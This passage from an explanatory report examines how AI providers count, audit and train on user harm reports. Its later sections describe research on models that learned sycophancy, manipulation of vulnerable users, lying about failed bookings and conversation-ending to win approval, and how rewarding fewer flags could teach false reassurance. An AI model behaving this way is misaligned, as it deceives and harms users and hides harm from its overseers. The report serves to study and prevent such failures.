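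The provider might conclude that the website is four times as harmful and improve it first, which would help the users who already find it easiest to complain. The same can happen with groups of people who differ in age, language or how much they expect a company to listen.

Researchers have measured such differences in the reports that residents send to city governments. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, studied reports of fallen trees and other street-tree problems in New York. They estimated that people reported similar problems three times as fast in downtown Manhattan as in Queens. Areas with higher incomes, more graduates and a larger white population tended to report faster. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (2023) estimated reporting rates from about 10 per cent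 in some census tracts to 90 per cent in others. It found that allowing for these differences made a city less likely to give low priority to non-white and poorer residents.

These rates show that a fourfold gap in reporting is not an extreme assumption, although they come from reports about trees and do not measure how often people flag an assistant's replies. Liu and colleagues also found that residents reported hazardous problems faster than minor ones, so a single reporting rate is unlikely to be right for all kinds of harm.

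### Auditing the replies nobody flagged

The most direct remedy is to read a random sample of unflagged replies. The provider then estimates the total as follows:

harmful replies ≈ confirmed flags + unflagged replies × (harmful replies found ÷ replies read)

In the example, a sample of 5,000 unflagged replies would contain about 9.5 harmful ones on average, but it could easily contain 5 or 15 by chance. If the auditors find 10, the formula gives 100 + 998,902 × 10/5,000, or about 2,100 harmful replies, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1,200 to 3,800. The auditors can conclude that the 100 confirmed flags are a small fraction of the harm, but they can't tell whether the harm has grown by a third since last month.

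A precise estimate requires reading many replies because the relative error falls only with the square root of the number of harmful replies found. To get within about 20 per cent of the true figure, auditors need to find around 100 harmful replies, which means reading some 50,000. At 80 replies a day, one reviewer would need about 63 working days to read 5,000 replies and 625 to read 50,000.

The auditors' own mistakes matter as well. If they wrongly mark one harmless reply in 200, they add 25 false cases to the 9.5 real ones. A provider that knows their error rates can correct for this:

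true share = (marked share − a) / (c − a)

Here a is the share of harmless replies that auditors mistakenly mark as harmful, and c is the share of harmful replies they catch. When harm is rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in a. If the provider believes a is 0.5 per cent when it is 0.6, and auditors catch 80 per cent of harmful replies, the estimate will be about 1,250 replies too high. It is safer to have a second auditor check every reply the first one marks.

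A random audit also needs a truly random sample, and privacy can make one hard to get. The people whose chats the auditors read have not asked anyone to look. If the provider lets users opt out, as it probably should, the users with the most sensitive conversations may be the ones who do, and the audit will miss whatever happens in those conversations. If a model rates the chats, as in *Who's in Charge?*, staff read fewer of them, but a person still has to check a sample of the model's ratings.

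### Sampling with help from a classifier

Auditors can read fewer replies if a classifier shows them where harm is more likely. Suppose it marks 20,000 of the unflagged replies as suspicious, and these contain 1,520 of the 1,900 harmful ones. The auditors read 1,000 suspicious replies and 4,000 of the others. They find about 76 harmful replies in the suspicious group and one or two in the rest. Each harmful reply they find counts as 20 in the suspicious group and about 245 in the rest, so the estimated total is, on average, 1,900.

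The general formula adds up 1/π for every harmful reply the auditors find, where π is the chance that the sampling procedure would choose that reply. In this example, for the same amount of reading, the typical error (one standard error) falls from about 620 replies with a simple random sample to about 350.

This works on average even if the classifier is inaccurate, as long as the provider knows every reply's chance of selection and that chance is never zero. A team under pressure will be tempted to read only the suspicious set, where it finds something to fix every few minutes. It would then count at most 1,520 harmful replies and never discover the kinds of harm that the classifier doesn't recognise. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unsuspicious replies, so the auditors should spend most of their time on those.

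### Correcting for the reporting rate

If the provider knows what share of harmful replies people flag, it can also correct the counts directly:

harmful replies ≈ confirmed flags ÷ reporting rate

For the website this gives 80/0.08 and for the app 20/0.02. Both come to 1,000, and the false difference disappears.

A provider can estimate the total number of harmful replies by dividing the number of confirmed flags by the reporting rate, but that rate is hard to estimate. If an audit finds 100 confirmed flags and an estimated 1,900 unflagged harmful replies, the estimated rate is 5 per cent. The provider can apply that rate to later months without repeating the audit if people's habits stay the same, but moving the report button would be enough to make the rate wrong. To compare the website with the app, the provider needs an audit of each, and each will be as imprecise as the one above.

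When the reporting rate is low, small errors can greatly change the estimated number of harmful replies. If the app's true reporting rate is 1 per cent rather than 2, the 20 reports represent 2,000 harmful replies, and if it is 4 per cent, they represent 500. Even if 2 per cent is correct, chance variation in a count of 20 would leave a range of roughly 600 to 1,550 harmful replies.

A provider can sometimes use a known fault to measure how often users report a problem. Suppose an assistant gave an out-of-date crisis-line number in 4,000 conversations before anyone corrected it. The provider can find those conversations by searching for the number. If users flagged the reply in 60 of them, the reporting rate was 1.5 per cent. It would be rash to apply this rate to insults, because users notice an insult as they read it but may have to dial a number to learn that it is out of date.

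Liu and colleagues found a way to estimate reporting rates without an audit, from repeated reports of the same problem. A count of problems that people have reported can't distinguish a neighbourhood with few fallen trees from one where few people report them. But once one resident has reported a tree, the city knows that the tree is there, and the speed at which further reports arrive shows how readily people report it. The estimate is:

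reporting rate = further reports ÷ total time watched after each first report

A similar method could work on an app where users create characters for others to talk to. Suppose three harmful characters stay online for 10, 20 and 30 days after their first reports and receive one, two and three further reports. That makes six reports over a combined 60 days, or 0.1 a day, so the first report of a similar harmful character would take ten days on average to arrive.

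The method assumes that reports arrive independently and at a steady rate while the problem lasts. The provider must also recognise when two reports concern the same problem, discard repeats from the same person and stop counting once the problem is gone. Liu and colleagues tested their estimates using storms, where they knew roughly when trees had fallen. The method fails for an ordinary chat reply because only one person reads it.

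This kind of correction cannot account for harms that people never report. If users flag insults but never notice convincing falsehoods, the provider has no confirmed flags for falsehoods to correct. Only an audit by people who can recognise the falsehoods will find them.

### When people disagree about harm

The calculations so far have assumed that 2,000 replies are definitely harmful. That is reasonable for a reply that recommends a dangerous dose, but careful people who read the same words disagree about whether many other replies are harmful.

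In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) measured how much raters differ. They used 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. They asked 123 people in the United States, chosen for variety in age, sex and ethnicity, to judge the chatbot's last reply in every conversation. Removing 19 raters for careless work left 104 judgements of each reply, while most studies use between three and five. Each rater answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "yes" counted as a judgement that the conversation was unsafe.

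The company's safety experts had labelled the same conversations, and the majority of raters disagreed with the expert label in 34 per cent of them. In 30 per cent, the expert judged the conversation unsafe and the majority judged it safe, while in 4 per cent it was the reverse. If users resemble these raters, they will leave many breaches of a provider's policy unreported because they see nothing wrong. However, the researchers had chosen provocative conversations, so disagreement is probably rarer in ordinary use.

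A majority vote also hides minority views. If 40 of 104 people consider a reply unsafe, the majority label is "safe", and someone who flags that reply looks mistaken even though more than a third of the raters would agree. Aroyo and colleagues published every rating with the rater's background so that others could study such differences. They acknowledge that sincere disagreement is hard to separate from the effects of carelessness or a badly designed task.

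In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) looked for the cases that divide people most. They took 5,692 existing test prompts (messages that a user might send to an assistant) and had a language model rewrite each one at 11 levels, from benign to clearly harmful. They selected 150 of the resulting 62,612 prompts, mostly from the middle of the range. One that divided people was a question about which objects people most often use to harm themselves, according to academic literature.

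One hundred Americans each rated every prompt from 0 to 100, for a total of 15,000 ratings. A question about the weather in Seattle defined 0, and a request for help with trafficking children defined 100. They rated each prompt as if an assistant had given a helpful and accurate answer. The raters also answered questions about their background, values, empathy and experience of abuse online.

The topic of the prompt mattered most. Features of the prompts explained 27 per cent of the variation in ratings, while features of the raters explained about 2 per cent, or 7 per cent when the analysis included interactions between the raters' traits. Harm to children, self-harm and crime raised the ratings. Psychological and social harm were associated with lower ratings, which is a reason to be cautious about using a panel's average to judge a complaint like the cancer patient's.

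People gave higher ratings if they had seen more abuse online or used social media more often. Raters who were male, liberal or more educated tended to give lower ones. Some traits mattered only for certain subjects. For example, ethnicity did not predict ratings by itself, but it affected how strongly people reacted to prompts about harm to children. These effects were too small for a provider to use them to guess what a particular user finds harmful.

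A person's own earlier ratings were more useful. The researchers gave language models ratings of 100 prompts and asked them to predict how each person would rate the other 50. GPT-5's predictions were off by an average of 19.5 points when it was given that person's ratings and 25.6 points when it was given the group's average ratings, so using personal ratings reduced the error by about a quarter. The group's averages hardly helped, since GPT-4.1 was off by 25.4 points with them and 26.3 points with no ratings.

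An error of almost 20 points is still large, and few users will rate 100 messages for an assistant. The raters were also judging imaginary exchanges between other people and a machine, so they could not know everything that someone who has just received a hurtful reply knows. But the result shows that differences between people are consistent enough to predict in part, so a provider that treats them all as random error discards useful information.

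### Expert labels

One option is to let experts decide. They know more than most users about medicines or suicide risk, and they have not just had an upsetting conversation. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with three certified psychiatrists. After practising with shared criteria for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists independently rated 360 replies by four language models to invented messages, written as if from people with mental-health problems. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and the severity of possible harm.

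The psychiatrists' agreement was poor. Their intraclass correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities, and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. This measure is 1 when raters agree perfectly and close to 0 when their scores are almost no guide to differences between the replies. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicide and self-harm than about those on attention deficit disorder, although providers most need reliable labels for replies on suicide.

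The three psychiatrists agreed least on whether a reply made the assistant's limits clear. One wanted the assistant to state explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional, and so gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Another was satisfied if the reply recommended professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues interviewed all three and concluded that they held different but defensible views of good care. An average of their scores would not represent any of those views.

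The study doesn't show that expert judgement is worthless. With only three raters, one person's strict standard can dominate a result. The intraclass correlation also comes out low when most replies are similar in quality, and the psychiatrists' average scores, between 3.6 and 4.2, suggest that many were. More precise instructions might have reduced the disagreement. For example, if the provider decides that every reply about suicide must mention that the assistant is an AI, any careful reader can check whether a reply does so.

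*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) supports that view. Psychologists and psychiatrists helped write specific criteria for replies to people with symptoms of psychosis, and human raters who applied them reached substantial agreement. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, raters disagreed most about replies that could reinforce hallucinations. The two studies used different raters and different replies, so the criteria may not be the only reason for the difference.

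Agreeing on criteria makes labels consistent, but somebody still has to choose the criteria. The psychiatrists would disagree about how explicit an assistant must be when writing the policy instead of when rating replies. That is better because the provider can publish the policy and users can object to it, but the view the policy adopts would still be an opinion rather than a fact.

Experts who read a transcript also know little about the person who received the reply. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) examined how much this matters for advice on health and money. The researchers asked three leading models general questions based on Reddit posts. Professionals in health care and finance wrote profiles of imaginary clients, some secure and others facing several problems at once, such as debt, illness and isolation. A judge then rated the safety of the same advice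 on a seven-point scale, with and without the client's profile.

When the judge had not seen the client's profile, the advice scored about 5, or "safe". When the judge had seen it, the same advice scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for the most vulnerable clients and 5 or 6 for clients with few problems. Including as many as five personal details in the original question, so that the model could adapt its advice, did not close the gap.

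The judge was a language model, and Kempermann and colleagues did not check its scores against those of human experts. A model may lower its score simply because it has just read about a client's debts. The exact size of the drop is therefore doubtful, but the direction is plausible, because advice to skip meals, for example, is riskier for a person with an eating disorder.

A user's report of harm can provide some of the information an expert lacks. A doctor can say whether habits affect the risk of a certain cancer, but may not know that relatives have been blaming the patient for months unless the patient says so. The provider needs both kinds of information to judge the AI's reply.

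Unlike someone reviewing a report, an auditor who reads a randomly chosen, unflagged reply has no account from the user, and will often pass a reply that hurt somebody. Random audits are therefore better at counting policy breaches than experiential harm. To estimate experiential harm, a provider could ask a random sample of users whether anything in a recent conversation had upset or harmed them. Some would ignore the question, and those who answered might differ from those who didn't, but the provider would also hear from people who didn't feel strongly enough to file a report.

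The table shows how far each kind of evidence can support the claims that a provider might want to make.

| Claim | A flag | A flag that a reviewer has checked | A random audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| This user objected to the reply | Strong evidence, barring slips and lies | Strong evidence, often with the reason | None, because nobody asks the user |
| The reply hurt this user | Good evidence, especially with the user's account | Stronger, if the context fits the account | Weak |
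| The reply broke the provider's policy | Weak (9 per cent did in the example) | Strong where the policy is specific, weaker where reviewers disagree | Equally strong, but only for the replies in the sample |
| The assistant is capable of this fault | A reason to look | Yes, if the log confirms the reply | Yes, if auditors find a case. Finding none does not rule it out. |
| The fault occurs in a certain share of replies | No | Only with a good estimate of the reporting rate | Yes, with a margin of error that is wide for rare harms |
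| One group suffers more harm than another | No | Only with a separate reporting rate for each group | Yes, if the sample from each group is large enough |
| Harm has increased since last month | No | Only if reporting habits have stayed the same | Yes, if both audits are large and use the same criteria |
| A reply that nobody flagged was harmless | No | No | Only for replies that auditors read, and less reliably for experiential harm |

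## Using reports to train the shared model

A confirmed report shows that the assistant can make a particular mistake. To keep it from repeating the mistake with other people, the provider has to change something all users share, such as the model, its instructions or the filters around it. Staff can interpret each report before anything changes, or software can train the model on users' reactions without anyone reading them. Automatic training is faster and cheaper, but it has caused the best-documented failures.

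The table lists five routes, from least to most direct. The delays are rough examples, since they depend on how often the provider releases new versions.

| Route | Steps | Delay | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| New test case | Staff turn the report into invented prompts with a pass mark and run them on every new version | Days to write, but users notice nothing until someone fixes the fault | The fix works only on the tested wording |
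| Revised written policy | Policy staff draft a rule, try it on past conversations, then add it to the model's instructions or train on replies that follow it | Hours or days through instructions, weeks or months through training | The rule is too broad, or the model ignores it |
| Safety-classifier example | Reviewers label the reply and some similar harmless ones, and engineers retrain the classifier and set its threshold | Days or weeks | The classifier blocks a subject instead of a harm |
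| Reviewed training example | A reviewer writes or chooses a better reply, and engineers add it to the next training run | Weeks or months | The model learns something broader than the reviewer intended |
| Reward from raw reactions | Software collects reactions, trains a reward model to predict them and trains the assistant to score well | Days, once the system is running | The assistant learns to please users or avoid complaints, whether or not its replies are harmful |

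### Routes that involve a reviewer

The safest way to use Singha's report is to build a test from it. Staff could write 400 fictional job applications, vary the surnames and email addresses, and count how often the assistant changes a name. This doesn't require his letter, so they can do it even if he left the training box unticked. The test would show whether a fix has worked and whether the fault returns in next year's model. Engineers should see only half of the applications while they work on the fix. Otherwise they may produce a model that handles those 400 correctly but still changes other Dalit surnames to "Sharma".

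The reply to the cancer patient calls for a change of policy. A rule against suggesting that users caused their own illness would have prevented it, but would also stop the assistant from answering a smoker who asks whether smoking caused their cough. A narrower rule, "Do not speculate about why a user became ill unless they ask", would allow that answer. To catch such side effects, policy staff should test a draft rule on past conversations where it shouldn't change the replies. The provider can put the rule in the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, and it will take effect the same day. Models don't follow such instructions every time, so the provider may also need to train on replies that follow the rule.

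A safety classifier needs examples of what to let through as well as what to stop. If engineers add 50 harmful replies about cancer and no harmless ones, the classifier may learn to block the whole subject, including ordinary advice for patients about chemotherapy. The classifier also needs the context of each reply. If it reads only the assistant's reply, it can't detect Singha's problem, because the name Sharma looks wrong only when compared with his draft.

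A reviewer can make a training example by writing a better reply for the model to imitate, or by marking the better of two replies for the reward model to learn from. This teaches the assistant what to write, which a classifier cannot do. But Ung and colleagues trained a chatbot on replies that always accepted criticism, and it then apologised for an old voting law. A training set built from harm reports therefore needs examples in which the assistant politely stands by a correct answer.

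Sometimes users write a better version of the model's output themselves. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) improved a tool at Tencent that suggests the next piece of code to programmers. Once a programmer had finished with the part of the file where a suggestion appeared, their software took the code left there as the right answer. It filtered out unsuitable cases and trained the model on the rest. The share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 per cent.

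People who report harm are seldom in the position of programmers, who are responsible for their code and can run it to see whether it works. Singha can supply his correct surname, but nobody should expect the cancer patient to write the reply the assistant should have given, and a person who received a dangerous dose may not know the safe one.

### Training on complaints that nobody has reviewed

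Users type far more complaints than reviewers could read, so engineers have tried to train on them automatically. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested this with two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. They marked the feedback in 109 conversations by hand and found it in more than half of users' later messages, most of it negative. They used GPT-4o-mini to find feedback on a larger scale. In the full conversations they had marked by hand, it detected only 36 per cent of the feedback, and 61 per cent of the messages it picked out were feedback.

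Rewarding a model for user praise is risky because it can teach the model to break its own safety rules. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than prompts picked at random. The researchers read some of them and found users praising the model for fulfilling requests it should have refused.

Liu, Zhang and Choi then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. The simplest method made replies more likely if users had praised them and less likely if users had complained. The results were mixed. With the LMSYS conversations, Vicuna's score on WildBench, a test of long, detailed requests from real users, fell from 26.0 to 21.3. With the WildChat conversations, Mistral's WildBench score rose from −19.0 to 11.7.

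They also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite replies that users had complained about, either with or without the complaint in view, and trained the small models on the new versions. Including the complaint raised scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, but lowered them in all four on WildBench, where Mistral's score dropped from 51.7 to 31.8 in the worst case. The researchers suggest that WildBench requests are already precise, so a model trained to infer unstated wishes follows them less closely. The best WildBench scores came from rewriting randomly chosen replies without using the feedback.

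These tests used small, old models and measured general usefulness, not harm. Still, they suggest that a complaint is more useful for finding a bad reply than for writing a good one. A strong model or a careful reviewer may write a better reply without trying to address every detail of the complaint.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a more direct method that needs no button, reviewer or separate reward model. In its example, a user asks for a YES or NO answer on whether water is wet, gets a longer one and complains, "I said YES or NO only." The software gives the model the original question together with this complaint and measures how the complaint changes the probability of each word in the original reply. If a word's probability fell, training makes that word less likely in future, and if it rose, more likely.

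This works when the user is right. But if a user wrongly insists that a correct dose is dangerous, the complaint may lower the probability the model assigns to the correct figure. In the statics problems, even recent models sometimes gave in to a mistaken objection. Training would then carry the error from one person's chat into the shared model, where it would affect everyone.

### Meta's experiment with hearts

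In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model for the Meta AI chatbot on reactions from its ordinary users. Users could press and hold a reply and choose a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction, and about 0.1 per cent of the chatbot's messages received one. The researchers chose hearts over thumbs because hearts best predicted whether new users would still be active in their second week. When hearts made up a 10-point larger share of a user's first-day feedback measure, the odds of staying were 8 per cent higher. The same difference was associated with 5 per cent higher odds for thumbs-ups and 7 per cent lower odds for thumbs-downs.

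The researchers trained a reward model on a million conversations, 100,000 of which ended in a reply that got a heart reaction. The model estimated the chance that the user would react with a heart, based on up to ten turns of the conversation. Hearts were a hundred times as common in the training set as in real use, so the estimates were too high. By the usual correction, a score of 50 per cent would mean a true chance of about 0.9 per cent. This doesn't matter if the model is only used to rank replies, but it would matter if staff read a similar score for harm flags as the probability that users will flag a reply.

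Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a larger model, Llama 3 70B, using separate reward models for helpfulness, safety and hearts. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and training moved it towards the one with the highest score, with the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Each run took one to two days on 256 Nvidia H100 chips. All three versions weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and only the weight on hearts differed. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

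| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent gain means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. Its 95 per cent confidence interval is 19 to 37 per cent. The moderate version's interval is about 1 to 19 per cent, so its true gain could be very small.

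Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in both versions, though the researchers give no figure. They say in their introduction that helpfulness and safety were maintained, which is hard to reconcile with a 16 per cent loss of helpfulness. The losses are in reward-model scores, so they don't measure how many more harmful replies users received.

The heart model sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals, because people seldom send a heart after a chatbot refuses a request. Han and colleagues tried to remove such examples from its training data with a simple safety classifier, but this made little difference. They left most of the data unchanged and relied on the safety reward to counteract the low scores.

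The trained assistants became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Their hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The aggressive version also learned to end conversations for no reason, with phrases like "bye, sending love!" Users often give a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. When one user repeatedly typed gibberish, the chatbot said goodbye each time. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, which would be a serious loss if a user had just mentioned wanting to die.

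A provider that trained a reward model on harm flags could expect some of these problems. A reward model learns whatever tends to accompany a reaction. If flags often follow replies about suicide or medicine, it may give low scores to replies on those subjects, and the assistant may learn to avoid them. It may also penalise correct refusals, although Liu, Zhang and Choi found that refusals were about as common before complaints as before praise. Most flags fall on harmless replies, so the model would mostly learn from replies that break no rule.

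The size of Meta's gains is no guide to how far flags would fall if a provider trained against them, because hearts show that users liked a reply and a missing heart isn't evidence of harm. A fall in flags would be harder to interpret than a rise in hearts, since people also stop flagging when they no longer notice the harm.

Han and colleagues found a less risky use for their reward model. They had it score the replies of ten earlier versions of the chatbot to the same 10,000 prompts, and the average scores closely tracked changes in how often users actually gave hearts (a correlation of 0.95). A provider could similarly use predicted flags as a warning before release. However, nobody had trained those ten versions to earn hearts, and a score is a less reliable guide to anything else once a model has learned to raise it.

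### How a small weight changes the preferred reply

A simple reward with two parts shows why the weight on approval matters so much:

reward = 0.3 × safety + w × approval

Suppose a user is convinced that his colleagues are spying on him and asks the assistant to confirm it. Reply A gently doubts the story and scores 0.9 for safety and 0.1 for approval. Reply B agrees that it sounds suspicious and scores 0.6 for safety and 0.8 for approval. These scores are invented.

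| Weight on approval (w) | Reward for A | Reward for B | Preferred reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.18 | A |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.26 | A |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.42 | B |

The two replies tie when A's weighted advantage in safety equals B's weighted advantage in approval: 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.6) = w × (0.8 − 0.1), which gives w ≈ 0.13. B therefore starts to score higher than A while approval has less than half the weight of safety. Meta's moderate weight of 0.1 is below this value and its aggressive weight of 0.3 is above it, but its researchers trained each goal on its own set of prompts, so the example does not describe their system exactly.

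The result depends on how widely the scores vary as well as on the weights. If engineers retrain the approval model and the gap between the two replies shrinks from 0.7 to 0.35, the replies now tie at a weight of about 0.26. If the gap grows, a weight that used to be safe may become unsafe. Retraining can therefore change the assistant's priorities by accident, even if the team keeps its weights fixed. When training keeps only the highest-scoring of several answers, as Meta's did, a lead of 0.01 has the same effect as a lead of 0.5.

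A minimum safety score is one way to avoid the trade-off. If the provider rejects every reply that scores below 0.7 for safety and uses approval only to choose among the rest, reply B loses at any weight. Han and colleagues suggest a similar rule for their farewells, in which hearts count only when a reply is also very helpful. The minimum depends on accurate safety scores, though. If the safety model mistakenly gives B 0.75, B passes and approval again determines whether it wins.

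### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked useful by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

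OpenAI called this an early assessment. It did not publish a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs reward, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

OpenAI's tests before release had not caught the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy that could block a release, and it went with the users' ratings. Those ratings were hardly an independent check, because the update had been trained partly on the same kind of feedback.

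OpenAI had noticed the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users at the time, so even a few days' exposure was considerable.

OpenAI promised several changes afterwards:

- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was only testers' judgement and the ratings looked good.
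- It would add sycophancy tests to its release process and improve its other evaluations.
- It would give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a version early.
- It would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That may help with flattery that people soon tire of. But the researchers at Meta warn that long-term signals, such as whether users return, are much harder to predict from a reply. Also, someone whose false belief the assistant keeps confirming may stay satisfied for months.

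### Models that learned whom to manipulate

The GPT-4o update pleased users in general. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found that training on ratings can also produce a model that behaves well with most people and harms a few. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. After each round, they made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, then collected new conversations.

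They used four situations in which a harmful reply could earn a good rating:

| Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| A user of a therapy chatbot wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | To encourage the user |
| A booking tool fails where the user can't see it | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
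| A user asks a political question that reveals their opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. At first every simulated user rewarded it, which the researchers admit is unrealistic for therapy. They then made only 2 per cent of the therapy users easy to exploit and gave them backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful acts when talking to those users, while giving appropriate advice to the other 98 per cent. It did so even when their backgrounds did not directly describe them as gullible.

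Standard safety methods did not reliably solve the problem. Mixing in ordinary safety data, even up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to fix the therapy model, though it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. In another test, GPT-4o-mini removed conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. This often helped, and stopped the booking assistant from lying about whether bookings had succeeded. But the assistant then learned to discourage users from booking at all, which GPT-4o-mini was less likely to notice.

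Two public tests for sycophancy and one for toxicity usually showed little change after training, and none when only 2 per cent of users were exploitable. Reading the model's written reasoning would not have been a dependable check either, because the model nearly always justified the harmful advice there by appealing to the user's well-being.

The researchers repeated the training with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one more than three times the size of the Llama model, and harmful behaviour increased in those models too. There seems to be no independent replication. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same period, in which models learned to convince real human evaluators that wrong answers were right. That study supports the general concern but not the finding about vulnerable users, because a model usually has no information about paid evaluators that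 it could use to exploit them.

Simulated users are also poor substitutes for people. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that the models were more sycophantic than real users but less sycophantic than simulated ones. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users were unusually polite, and that just telling them to use fewer polite phrases changed the difficulty level of 11 of 18 tasks. The simulations by Williams and colleagues therefore can't show how often real users would reward manipulation. But their most worrying result holds even if only a small minority do, and the conversations in which Claude confirmed users' delusions and got a thumbs-up suggest that such a minority exists.

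### Repeated updates

A provider that trains on user reactions will probably do so repeatedly, so each model will learn from conversations the previous one produced. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, used 127 simulations, some lasting a simulated year, to study how errors build up. Small language models, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, did 30 tasks a day. Each night they trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successful. In most simulations, the task was to find and buy a suitable product in an artificial online shop.

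When the judge had access to the true outcome, the model's average score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, it improved for about a week and then declined. In five runs of a year each, where it also received the user's comments, its average score peaked at 52 and ended at 5.

Kongsilp then had a separate model judge success from the user's reaction alone. One version counted a conversation as a success if a user who had received nothing wrote, "thank you so much for trying to help me!", and left. Three of the five models trained with this judge learned from such failures on the first night and almost stopped buying anything. Kongsilp then built a version that ignored reactions that didn't give a clear verdict. Four of its five models still scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, but by day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and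 22, even though at most a tenth of what they learned from was wrong. Kongsilp does not know why. The models may have had too few usable reactions, with only about two a day compared with 20 for the judge that had access to the outcome.

The judge failed when users could not see the result. In a customer-service test, customers thanked the assistant without knowing whether it had changed their booking correctly. The judge detected their gratitude accurately, but 80 per cent of the conversations it accepted were failures. The larger model's success rate fell from 23 to 4 per cent in 30 days. Part of this decline may have had another cause, since the rate also fell to 13 per cent when the model was trained only on real successes.

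The models were tiny, all the users were simulated, and most conditions had only three to five runs. Kongsilp also designed the shop's users and built the last judge after seeing how the previous one had failed. The resulting advice is still sensible. A provider should avoid training on unclear reactions, add verified outcomes, and trust a verdict only if the user could check the result.

The cancer patient's account is therefore good evidence that the reply hurt, because the patient could tell. A user's thanks for advice about a medicine is poor evidence that the advice was safe. Even within a single conversation, the same user can be reliable about what hurt but not about what was safe.

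Repeated training on feedback can make a model less safe even when the feedback looks harmless. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) describes an experiment in which Qwen3 14B, a medium-sized open model, was repeatedly trained to answer as it would have after hearing from a simulated user. The user was friendly, accepted refusals and often praised them. But the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled in a safety test rose from 31 per cent to as much as 64 per cent. The training used a small set of harmful requests, and randomly generated harmless ones did not have this effect, so ordinary feedback would not necessarily cause it. Still, a provider can't assume that an update is safe just because the users' feedback was pleasant.

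### Why a lack of flags is a poor reward

It may seem safer to penalise flags than to reward praise, since nobody wants an assistant that users report for harm. But a model can avoid flags without becoming less harmful. If p is again the share of replies that are harmful, and s and f are the shares of harmful and harmless replies that users flag, then:

flags per reply = ps + (1 − p)f

Training that reduces flags can lower p, f or s. The provider wants a lower p. A lower f may only mean that the assistant has become less irritating. A lower s means that users report less of the harm that occurs, perhaps because the assistant now hides it better.

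In the example of a million replies, users flagged 100 of the 2,000 harmful ones. Suppose the assistant learns to sound more confident and sympathetic, and the reporting rate for harmful replies falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. Even if the number of harmful replies then doubled to 4,000, users would flag only 40 of them. Total flags, including those on harmless replies, would fall by about 6 per cent, from 1,098 to about 1,036, so the assistant would appear to have improved if judged by flags.

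The same thing can happen with a single question. Suppose a user asks whether a painkiller is safe to take with another medicine, and it isn't. If 2 users in 1,000 would flag an honest warning because it alarms them, but only 1 in 1,000 would flag false reassurance because few people connect a later illness with the chat, a reward that subtracts a point for every flag gives the false reassurance a slightly higher average score. The model could then learn to deceive users without anyone intending it, as long as it sometimes writes both kinds of answer during training.

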